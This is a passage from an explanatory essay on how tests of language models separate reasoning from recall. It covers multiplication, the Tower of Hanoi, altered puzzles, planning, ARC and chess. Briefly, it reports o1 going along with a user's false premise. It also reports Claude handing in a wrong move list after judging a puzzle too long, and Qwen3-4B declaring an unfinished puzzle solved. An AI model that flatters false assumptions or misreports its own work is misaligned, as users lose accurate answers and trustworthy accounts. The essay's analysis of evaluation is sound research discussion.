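      48199       1 × 48199
    1445970      30 × 48199
    9639800     200 × 48199
  481990000   10000 × 48199
  ---------
  493123969
```

Each row takes several smaller steps. To get 3 × 48,199, you work from the right. 3 × 9 is 27, so you write 7 and carry 2. For the next digit, 3 × 9 + 2 is 29, so you write 9 and carry 2. Then 3 × 1 + 2 is 5, which you write with nothing to carry. 3 × 8 is 24, so you write 4 and carry 2, and 3 × 4 + 2 is 14. This gives 144,597. Because the 3 stands for 30, you add a zero, which makes the row 1,445,970.

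The middle of the product is the hardest part to get directly. Its fifth digit from the right depends on five small products and a carry of 3 from the previous column:

1×4 + 3×8 + 2×1 + 0×9 + 1×9 + 3 = 42

So the digit is 2, with 4 to carry. A model that answers immediately has to write the leftmost digits first, although the carries come from the right. It can also do only a limited amount of calculation per token. If it writes out the rows first, it can read each result back from its own text, and each token requires only a small step.

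Errors in small models fit this account. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that models multiply less accurately when a problem involves more carrying. Its 2-billion-parameter model got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, but 92.7% of those wrong digits matched the right digit in being odd or even, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. The model had evidently computed some information about the right digit even when its answer was wrong.

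A chain of thought can help even without examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, which raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set. For multiplication, Dziri and colleagues included examples in the prompt, such as 35 × 90, with every step written out. Accuracy was higher than with plain questions, but the gain shrank to nothing as the problems got larger. GPT-4's 44% on five-digit problems came from a later test with different examples, so how the examples set out the steps may matter too.

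Reasoning models need to write out a lot of working. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found that leading models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not check what ran on the companies' servers, so they treated the scores as upper bounds. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), frontier models passed the earlier limit of five digits and stayed above 50% up to eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models' scores collapsed at four digits and every model failed at fifteen.

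Testers can easily overstate the gain from reasoning when they compare different models. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60% of 149 puzzles, while GPT-4o, which answers directly, solved 30%. But o3 was also a newer model with different training, so testers can't attribute all of the extra 30 points to its room to reason.

### Several attempts

A tester can also let the model try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

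1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers use the term pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With GPT-4's 44% on five-digit multiplication, five attempts would include a correct answer about 94% of the time, but someone still has to pick it out. One method that needs no outside knowledge is to take the most common answer. If no two wrong answers are the same, this method selects the right one whenever it appears at least twice, which happens about 73% of the time. A person or program that could recognise the right answer would raise that to about 94%.

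Both figures are calculated as if every problem were equally hard. If GPT-4 always solves some problems and always fails others, more attempts don't help. They also don't help when p is zero, and p was nearly zero for GPT-4 with plain questions.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that prompts don't reach, but it can also teach a new one. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, up to four digits by two. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. The same thing happened when they trained it on fully worked solutions, and when they kept training long after its scores had levelled off, which cost $50,000 for the version trained only on answers. They estimated that covering every problem up to five digits by five would take 9.1 billion examples and cost about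 $12 million using only the answers.

GPT-3 had learned something, since it solved problems that were not in the training set. It had not learned a procedure that worked for numbers of any length, which is what Marcus would expect from his experiment with even and odd numbers. But the way numbers are encoded also matters. Kreitner and colleagues encoded each number as a single token containing its binary digits, and even small language models then learned to do basic arithmetic almost perfectly. Because they trained models on this new encoding, their result shows what a network can learn but doesn't reveal a hidden ability in GPT-5.

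The amount of training roughly indicates whether fine-tuning drew out an ability or created it. If a few dozen examples are enough, the model probably had most of the skill already. After 1.8 million examples, it is fairer to say that the training created the skill.

### When help supplies the answer

Five-digit multiplication is easy for a model with a calculator. The model only has to identify that it should multiply, copy two numbers correctly and report the result. Its success shows that the model and calculator together can multiply, and that the model can identify when to use the calculator. It is not evidence that the model can multiply alone.

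A simple check for this kind of help is whether a system without the ability would also succeed with it. A hint that contains the answer fails the check, because a model that could only copy text would then answer correctly. Having someone who already knows the right answer choose the best of many outputs also fails, because on yes-or-no questions that person could get a perfect score by choosing among coin flips. The prompt "Let's think step by step" passes, because it contains no information about any particular problem.

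Code that the model writes itself is harder to classify. The model needs only a multiplication sign to multiply two numbers in Python, because the computer does the arithmetic. When no ready-made command solves a puzzle, the model has to supply a method for the computer to carry out, although it may have memorised the program if the puzzle is famous.

### Should a general intelligence need a special prompt?

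In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. It is hard to say when a language model is trying. When gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct copied its opponent's terrible king moves, it wasn't trying to win, so its loss was poor evidence of how well it could play. On this account, a good prompt gets the model to try. The account is also stricter than the maximum defined above because it requires reliable success. A model that multiplies correctly 44% of the time has some capability as measured by the maximum, but it doesn't succeed reliably.

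Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), warned that testers can overlook obstacles that stop a model from showing a competence it has. For example, we let people use pencil and paper for long multiplication, so a model that has to answer at once is taking a harder test. Millière and Rathkopf also warned against dismissing a model's method just because people do the task differently.

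Marcus cares more about how models behave under ordinary conditions. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, he argued that nobody can build reliable agents on systems whose answers change when someone changes "a word or two in irrelevant ways". That is a good reason not to depend on such a system. Careful elicitation doesn't solve this problem, because a company that deploys a model can't know in advance which wording will fail.

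But people need the right conditions too, so needing them doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence. The important difference is that a person asked to do a long multiplication reaches for a pencil without being told, whereas in 2023 the tester usually had to tell GPT-4 to write out its steps. Reasoning models do this unprompted, so the complaint about special prompts is now much weaker for multiplication.

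### Apple's puzzle study

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a study from Apple, tested whether reasoning models could solve larger and larger versions of four puzzles. The researchers wanted tasks whose difficulty they could control and which were less likely than published exams to have leaked into the training data. A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each size.

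In the Tower of Hanoi, discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives

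T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, the model began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of its 64,000-token allowance left.

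Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Chan's explanation is that they already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and had trouble only with carrying out hundreds of steps by hand. The researchers got the same result with the checkers puzzle, whose method they thought was less familiar to the models. This makes Chan's explanation less complete, but it also suggests that the models were limited by their ability to carry out the steps.

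### A knockout blow?

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the study "pretty devastating" and saw it as more evidence that neural networks break down on problems unlike their training data. Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with classical AI in 1957, and first-year students write programs to solve it. Marcus thought that if a billion-dollar system couldn't solve it, the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI seemed "truly remote". He repeated the argument in the Guardian in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, adding that a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve the puzzle with practice.

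Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs. He replied, much as he had to Legg in 2023, that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. Chan answered that human intelligence works in many fields even though people can't write out a thousand moves perfectly. Part of that intelligence is noticing that a program would do the job better and writing one. Marcus can define AGI more strictly, but a failure to meet his definition is then weak evidence about how far models are from human intelligence. The comparison with a seven-year-old is also loose. As a reader of Chan's post pointed out, a child who moves real discs can see the position after every move, while the models had to write out the whole solution from a verbal description.

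### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It argued that long answers would exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, the final answer alone has these lengths:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning |
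|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Nearly always correct |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Correct less than 80% of the time |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Almost never correct |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | First error around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | First error before move 50 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Could not fit in 64,000 tokens |

The objection is right about fifteen discs, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped everything above twelve from a revised version of their paper. But it doesn't explain the failures with eight discs. Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the 255 moves needed are well within the limit, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake came at around move 40.

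Lawsen told readers that he had meant his comment as obvious satire and was dismayed when people took it seriously (quoted in Kellogg 2025). An early version contained a mistake in its token calculation, and Marcus dismissed it as "error-ridden" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Kellogg still thought Lawsen had found real problems.

Chan gave a better version of the objection after reading the models' output. From nine discs upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It then gave the correct algorithm and a wrong list of moves, without working through the moves. Giving up on the task in this way would also explain why it wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles. A simulator that checks only the list of moves gives this the same mark as a full attempt that contains a mistake.

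Small errors might also add up. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. At 99.99% per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens is perfect only 37% of the time. But this can't account for Claude's drop between seven and eight discs. Suppose it solved seven discs 80% of the time. With the same error rate per move, its accuracy on eight discs would be

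0.8^(255/127) ≈ 64%

It was close to zero. Either the error rate per move rose with the size of the tower, or the model approached the larger task differently.

A related objection was that random sampling had caused the failures. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the most likely token. It then failed at eight discs, where its accuracy with sampling had been 18.2%. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but always picking the most likely token can also lead to mistakes.

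### River crossings that nobody can solve

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, was decisive for those puzzles. The Apple researchers had used a three-seat boat for the larger crossings, including those with six or more pairs, but the puzzle can't be solved with that boat for more than five pairs. A model that correctly reported this would have scored zero.

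In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argued that their conclusion still held because most models failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only eleven crossings. They suspected the models had seen few examples of the puzzle. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, so a model that fails is probably trying to solve the puzzle rather than reciting an answer. He added that eleven crossings can be harder to find than 31 moves of a fixed procedure, since the solver has to search among many possible crossings.

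The block puzzle test had a milder fault. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be very hard to find, but the simulator accepted any valid one. A model that followed the instructions might have tried to solve a harder problem than the one the researchers were marking.

### Solving the puzzle with code

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for fifteen discs. Nearly all the programs were correct, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, but the result is easy to believe because the program is short and appears in many textbooks.

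Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools because they wanted to test reasoning and because the models had probably seen ready-made programs for these puzzles. They compared this to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. Marcus made the same comparison and added that success with code was a "huge vindication" of his case for combining neural networks with symbols. Chan thought testers should judge the system people actually use, a model with a code interpreter.

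A language model that writes and runs its own programs may well be a hybrid by Marcus's broad definition. But it gained this ability through more training and a connection to an ordinary computer, a much smaller change than the several paradigm shifts Marcus and Davis predicted in 2023.

Willison thought the Apple study had received far more attention than it deserved. He considered it a more thorough version of the trick questions people had long used to catch language models out.

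### Later reruns

Some of the failures with the Tower of Hanoi persisted in a later test. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer reasoning model from Google. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the current position, so no answer could run out of room. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from four discs on. They mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

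Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had the same trouble in an example from *BeyondBench* (2025). Answering without extended reasoning, it played correctly with seven discs until move 23, when it placed a large disc on a smaller one. It kept making illegal moves and declared the puzzle finished after 63 moves, although seven discs require 127. Six discs require 63, so it may have been following the pattern for a smaller tower.

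The river-crossing results were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with three pairs and a two-seat boat, where most of Apple's models had failed. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. These take 197 crossings but are easy, because two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without separating any actor from their agent. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where few routes work, so solution length was a poor measure of how hard a puzzle was for the model.

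By 2026, tools made a large difference on tasks with many steps. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of whether models could predict the next step of a problem after increasingly long chains of reasoning. At a depth of 255, the frontier models Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 were almost always right when they could run code and almost never right when they couldn't. The gap supports Marcus's claim that language models are poor substitutes for conventional algorithms. It gives much less support to his conclusion that AGI is remote, because a model doesn't have to substitute for an algorithm that it can write and run.

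## Puzzles with changed names or rules: telling reasoning from recall

When a model solves a well-known puzzle, it may have worked out the answer or remembered it. To tell which, a tester can use an altered task, a familiar problem whose names, rules or wording have been changed so that a memorised answer no longer works. If the change only blocks memory, the new score shows how often the model can work the problem out. But most changes have other effects, such as making the problem harder, and the tester has to rule these out.

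### Addition in base 9

We normally write numbers in base 10, where a column overflows into the next one at ten. In base 9 it overflows at nine, so there is no digit 9, and the number after 8 is 10. The method of adding stays the same:

```
base 10:  57 + 26 = 83    7 + 6 is ten plus 3, so write 3 and carry 1
base 9:   57 + 26 = 84    7 + 6 is nine plus 4, so write 4 and carry 1
```

In both cases the next column is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8. Mitchell used other number bases as an example in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* because someone who understands addition should be able to do sums they haven't practised.

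Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven kinds of familiar task and an altered version of each. For addition, they named the base in the prompt and gave the models 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. To check that a model had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. GPT-4's scores were:

| Base | Immediate answer | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | "Which number comes next?" |
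|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 88% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 87% | 91% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 89% | 100% |

GPT-4's score of 39% in base 9 fits neither a fully general method of addition nor mere recitation of base-10 sums. A general method should have worked about as well in base 9 as in base 10, while recitation should have got almost nothing right. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. How often a base appeared in its training data seems to have mattered more than how much the base differed from ten.

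The base 9 sums were slightly harder than the base 10 sums. A sum such as 23 + 14 has the same answer, 37, in both bases, so a model could get it right while ignoring the instruction. Wu and colleagues evidently left such sums out, since an early version of Claude scored 99.8% in base 10 but 0.2% in base 9. Every base 9 sum therefore required carrying, whereas about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 do not. But this can't explain GPT-4's drop, because when GPT-4 answered immediately, it got all the base 10 sums right, including those that required carrying.

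GPT-4 must have learned a method for adding in base 10, rather than simply memorising the answers, but it couldn't easily adapt that method to base 9. There are only 8,100 two-digit sums, few enough to memorise, but there are 81 million four-digit ones. GPT-4 got 83% of the four-digit sums right in base 10 and 15% in base 9. Critics often call using such a narrow method recall too, but it lets a model solve new problems of the usual kind, which memorised answers alone would not.

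The sixteen worked examples more than doubled GPT-4's score in base 9. They didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so GPT-4 still had to do the sums. Its first score had understated what it could do when shown examples. Wu and colleagues noted that a gap remained and that adding more examples helped less and less.

### Swapping the knights and bishops

Wu and colleagues also asked models whether short chess openings were legal, first from the normal starting position and then with each side's knights and bishops swapped. They used 400 openings, half of them legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 88% with the normal position and 54% with the altered one. Random guessing would score at least 54% about one time in thirteen.

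GPT-4 had understood the change, because it correctly answered every question about where the knights and bishops now stood, but it couldn't use that information to follow four moves. This supports Marcus's complaint that language models transfer poorly to new conditions, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had only memorised ordinary openings. Karvonen's small chess network tracked the board accurately in games it had never seen, yet it would probably fail this test too, because every game in its training began from the same position.

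The size of the drop varied greatly between tasks. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 what a program would output in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, its score fell from 73% to 25%. On logic problems whose premises they had rewritten to contradict common sense, its score fell only from 99% to 83%. They suspected that a model could take a shortcut on the logic problems by swapping the strange words for ordinary ones, solving the familiar version and swapping the words back. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks also tended to do better on the altered ones, so ordinary benchmark scores did give some indication of more general ability.

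### Blocksworld under other names

Researchers can also change a task's wording while keeping all its rules. In Blocksworld, a standard problem for planning programs, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. The hand must be empty to pick up a block, and the block must have nothing on top of it. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks and used a program to check its plans.

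They then disguised the same problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means to pick up a block, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. In a second disguise, random strings replace the words. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, repeated the test with newer models, including a preview of the reasoning model o1. These are the scores without a worked example in the prompt:

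| Model | Ordinary words | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | not given |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, solved every problem in all three versions, in about a quarter of a second each. It treats names only as labels, like the letters in algebra. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation, and GPT-4 clearly had not learned the rules of Blocksworld in that form. A worked example with the reasoning written out raised GPT-4's score on the misleading version to only 9%.

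The researchers also gave models a key for translating the misleading words back into ordinary ones. With the key, GPT-4 reached 10%, well below the roughly 35% expected if the words had been the only obstacle. It could translate and sometimes plan, but it had trouble doing both in the same answer.

Notation also affected the results. On the ordinary problems, GPT-4 found 210 correct plans when the prompt was in English, but only 106 when it was in PDDL, the formal language that planning programs read. o1-preview scored 53% with the misleading words, which it received in English, and 37% with the random strings, which it received in PDDL, so the notation may explain part of the drop.

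Even so, o1-preview ended the pattern of near-total failure on disguised problems. It solved 37% of problems written in newly invented random strings. Retrieving plans that resembled ones in the training data can hardly explain that result, though it had been the best explanation of language models' low scores before o1-preview's release. The model was still unreliable, solving only 24% of ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 moves.

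### Newer models on disguised planning problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models without tools on much harder problems. They generated 360 new problems in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and then replaced every name with a random string.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
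|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised puzzles. For instance, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never the other four. If it had depended on remembered strategies, the disguise should have lowered its score much more in the domains it didn't recognise. But it solved seven fewer problems in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognising a disguised puzzle is also a kind of abstraction, and a person who did it would get credit for insight.

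Some models now make few mistakes on the easier problems that Valmeekam and colleagues designed. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of the problems across four sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without help from a planning program. GPT-5.4 did much worse without that help.

Names still affect some models. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems. The possible moves and the shortest solutions stayed the same, so by design the problems were as hard as before. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all renamed. It never refused to answer, but it proposed more moves that were badly written or impossible.

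Valmeekam and colleagues were therefore right that the models of 2023 could hardly plan without familiar words. But that weakness was not permanent, and Corrêa and colleagues attribute most of GPT-5's improvement to training for problems that require reasoning. The newer models use far more computing power than the planning programs they now rival.

### Stories about mistaken beliefs

Psychologists use stories about mistaken beliefs to test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people think. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. A child who answers that Sam expects chocolate passes the test. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that recent GPT models passed such tests. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) recounts that this led to the claim that theory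 of mind had emerged spontaneously, since nobody had designed or trained the models for these tasks.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied the same month with small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate. In *How Not to Test GPT-3*, Marcus and Davis objected that the original tests are widely discussed online, so the model had probably seen them with their answers.

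GPT-3.5's mistake is good evidence for their explanation, because "chocolate" is the correct answer to the original story. We would have no particular reason to expect that answer from a model that was simply bad at reasoning about beliefs. But Ullman tried only a few changes, and he argued that in this field failures should count for more than average success. That is reasonable when a child who understood the original story would almost certainly get the changed one right too. As a general rule, though, it would let someone who tried enough changes disprove almost any ability.

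Kosinski later used a stricter test. He matched each story about a mistaken belief with similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and gave a model credit only if it got the whole set right, so a model that always answered with the label would fail. GPT-4 passed most of the sets. The 2025 survey reports that the strongest models match and sometimes exceed the human average on standardised tests of theory of mind, but that researchers still disagree about how far the ability generalises.

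### Other reasons for a lower score

People might also do worse on altered tasks. Wu and colleagues suggested that people might score lower under time pressure but not if they had enough time to think and revise, though they didn't test this. Valmeekam and colleagues gave people only the ordinary version of Blocksworld, on which they did much better than GPT-4. A person who had to plan with "attack" and "harmony" would probably write out a key first and still make more mistakes than usual. Without a human score on the altered version, we can't tell how much of a model's drop is peculiar to models.

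Altering a puzzle can also add a step. In letter-string puzzles, the solver sees "abc" change to "abd" and has to change "ijk" in the same way, to "ijl". Webb (2025) describes two studies that tried such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse, and critics concluded that the models had been imitating similar puzzles in their training data. But a solver who already knows that L follows K in the normal alphabet has to find K in a shuffled list and read off the next letter, so a model could understand the analogy and still get the letter wrong.

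The content of a mistake can help decide between these explanations. In January 2025 a writer for the website Mind Matters gave o1 a two-door version of the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors (*AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent*). In the two-door version, the player picks door 1 and the host shows a goat behind door 2, so the car must be behind door 1 and switching would always lose. But o1 answered that switching would win two times out of three, which is correct for the original puzzle, and even explained what would happen if the car were behind door 3. That door can only have come from the original puzzle, so this mistake is much clearer evidence of recall than a lower score would be.

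The same writer told o1 about "90-degree tic-tac-toe", in which the grid is rotated a quarter turn to the right. This doesn't change the game, because a rotated three-by-three grid looks the same. When he asked which direction of rotation would be harder for expert players, o1 chose left. The transcript identifies him only as Gary, but he is probably the economist Gary Smith, who often writes for the site, not Gary Marcus.

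This answer is harder to interpret because o1 had no famous puzzle to recite and the questions assumed that the rotation made a difference. In its first reply, o1 wrote that the gameplay "might remain the same", but it then went along with the user's assumption. Asking directly whether the rotation changes the game would have shown whether o1 could work out that it doesn't. Failing to correct a user's false assumption is a real fault, but it doesn't show that o1 couldn't work this out.

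The article also describes a test by the computer scientist Abhijit Mahabal. He swapped the knights and bishops but also swapped how they move, so the game was ordinary chess with two names exchanged. o1 described it as a new and more complex game, failing to notice that the two changes cancelled out. In the test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 had instead been unable to apply a change that did affect play. Each of these exchanges with o1 was a single trial.

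### Grid puzzles as text and as objects

François Chollet took a different approach to the problem of memory in his 2019 ARC puzzles by giving each one its own rule, so there is no usual version to remember. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

People see the grids as pictures, but GPT-4 had to read them as text, with a number for each colour. A vertical line looks like this:

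```
0 3 0
0 3 0
0 3 0
```

In 2023 Yudong Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 fifty of the simplest ARC puzzles as text, and it solved 13. Turning a grid into a single sequence separates the parts of a shape, as it does with a drawn chessboard. A vertical line in a three-by-three grid, for example, becomes 0 3 0 0 3 0 0 3 0. When the researchers used a separate program to turn each grid into a list of objects, such as a line of colour 3 in the second column, GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many.

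By finding the objects, the program had solved part of the puzzle for GPT-4. But people can find them by sight, so the text version was a harder test for GPT-4 than the pictures are for a person. Notation doesn't explain the whole gap, though. On ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles built around simple concepts such as "inside" and "above", people solved about 90% and GPT-4 about a third. Even if a list of objects had doubled GPT-4's score there too, people would still have been well ahead.

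### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, has since released two harder versions. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), untrained people can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but the winning program in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the hidden ones. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry a year later solved 91%. Commercial models, which don't have the contest's limits on computing power, have scored higher. On ARC Prize's list of results, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

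Keeping the puzzles hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on similar ones, as the winners of the 2025 contest did with artificially generated data. A score of 95% therefore doesn't show that a model would do as well on a type of puzzle it hadn't been prepared for.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is less predictable. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

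Part of that rise came from changes to the test set-up. In July OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other compressed long records so that it could continue. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a direct comparison for a later model. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its reasoning between turns. GPT-6.2's perfect score came from the set-up that preserved reasoning, but the set-up can't explain all of the improvement since the spring, because even 62.7% is far above 1%.

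Smaller systems have improved too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 75.6% on the public ARC-AGI-3 contest leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. It tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records in a file which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. The developers didn't train the model on the test games, so it had to learn each game's rules while playing.

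ARC Prize observed something similar in GPT-6 Astra, which wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the position. It needed fewer actions than the median person tested on 96% of levels. In 2025 Marcus had argued that language models fail because they don't build a stable model of a situation and update it. GPT-6 Astra built such a model for games it had never seen, although it built it as written text and depended on the surrounding software to preserve it.

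## Counting errors: how often a model must be right

Even when a model can do a task, a tester has to decide how to count its mistakes. In September 2023 Mathieu Acher, who had set out to reproduce Slatton's chess result with many more games, found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced an illegal move in 16% of its games against Stockfish, but that only 0.3% of its moves in those games were illegal. A sceptic could accurately quote the first figure and an optimist the second.

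### Acher's 878 games

*Debunking the Chessboard* covers 878 games by four OpenAI models. (Acher wrote 858 in his closing summary, but his counts for the four models add up to 878.) The models played against a program that picked legal moves at random and against Stockfish, at levels Acher took to be between 1300 and 2000 Elo. His budget was about $100, so he could try only a small sample of the possible prompts and settings.

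The completion models received a PGN record with a header from an imaginary world championship match. The chat models were told to play as a grandmaster and then received the moves as separate messages. Acher counted a game as illegal if the model ever wrote anything other than a legal move. By that rule, an older completion model, text-davinci-003, failed in 72 of 73 games, and the chat version of GPT-3.5 failed in 28 of 30 against Stockfish.

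gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct failed in 70 of 439 games against Stockfish, but few of those failures were mistakes about the board:

| What the model wrote | Games |
|---|---|
| "1-0" or the start of it, meaning that White has won | 53 |
| A pawn promotion that didn't name the new piece | 6 |
| The start of a written comment | 5 |
| A move that the position didn't allow | 6 |

In a PGN file, "1-0" follows the last move when Black resigns. The model nearly always wrote it when playing Black, and in 44 of the 48 cases that Acher checked with Stockfish, White was clearly winning. He could not decide whether this was resigning or an accident of text completion. His header, which gave the result as 1-0 before the first move, may have made this more likely.

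If a tester doesn't count results, comments and unfinished promotions as errors, 1.4% of games still contain illegal moves. That matches the six illegal moves in Acher's list, although he then describes eight. In three of the eight, the model moved a piece that was shielding its king, and in three others it jumped one piece over another. One of the remaining two came in a game of 174 moves.

GPT-4 failed in 30 of its 94 games against Stockfish (32%), and on 0.66% of its moves. Nearly all of these failures were real chess moves that the position didn't allow. Acher also completed GPT-4's unfinished promotions automatically, which he didn't do for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. GPT-4 failed in twice as many games as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when all failures are counted, and in more than twenty times as many when only real but illegal moves are counted.

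### From moves to games

Small errors add up over the moves of a game, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. If each move is illegal with probability p, and errors are independent, a game of n moves contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made 70 illegal outputs in 23,066 moves, and its games averaged about 52 moves:

1 − (1 − 0.00303)^52 ≈ 0.15

This is close to the 16% that Acher observed. To keep 99% of 50-move games clean, a model would need

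p = 1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.0002

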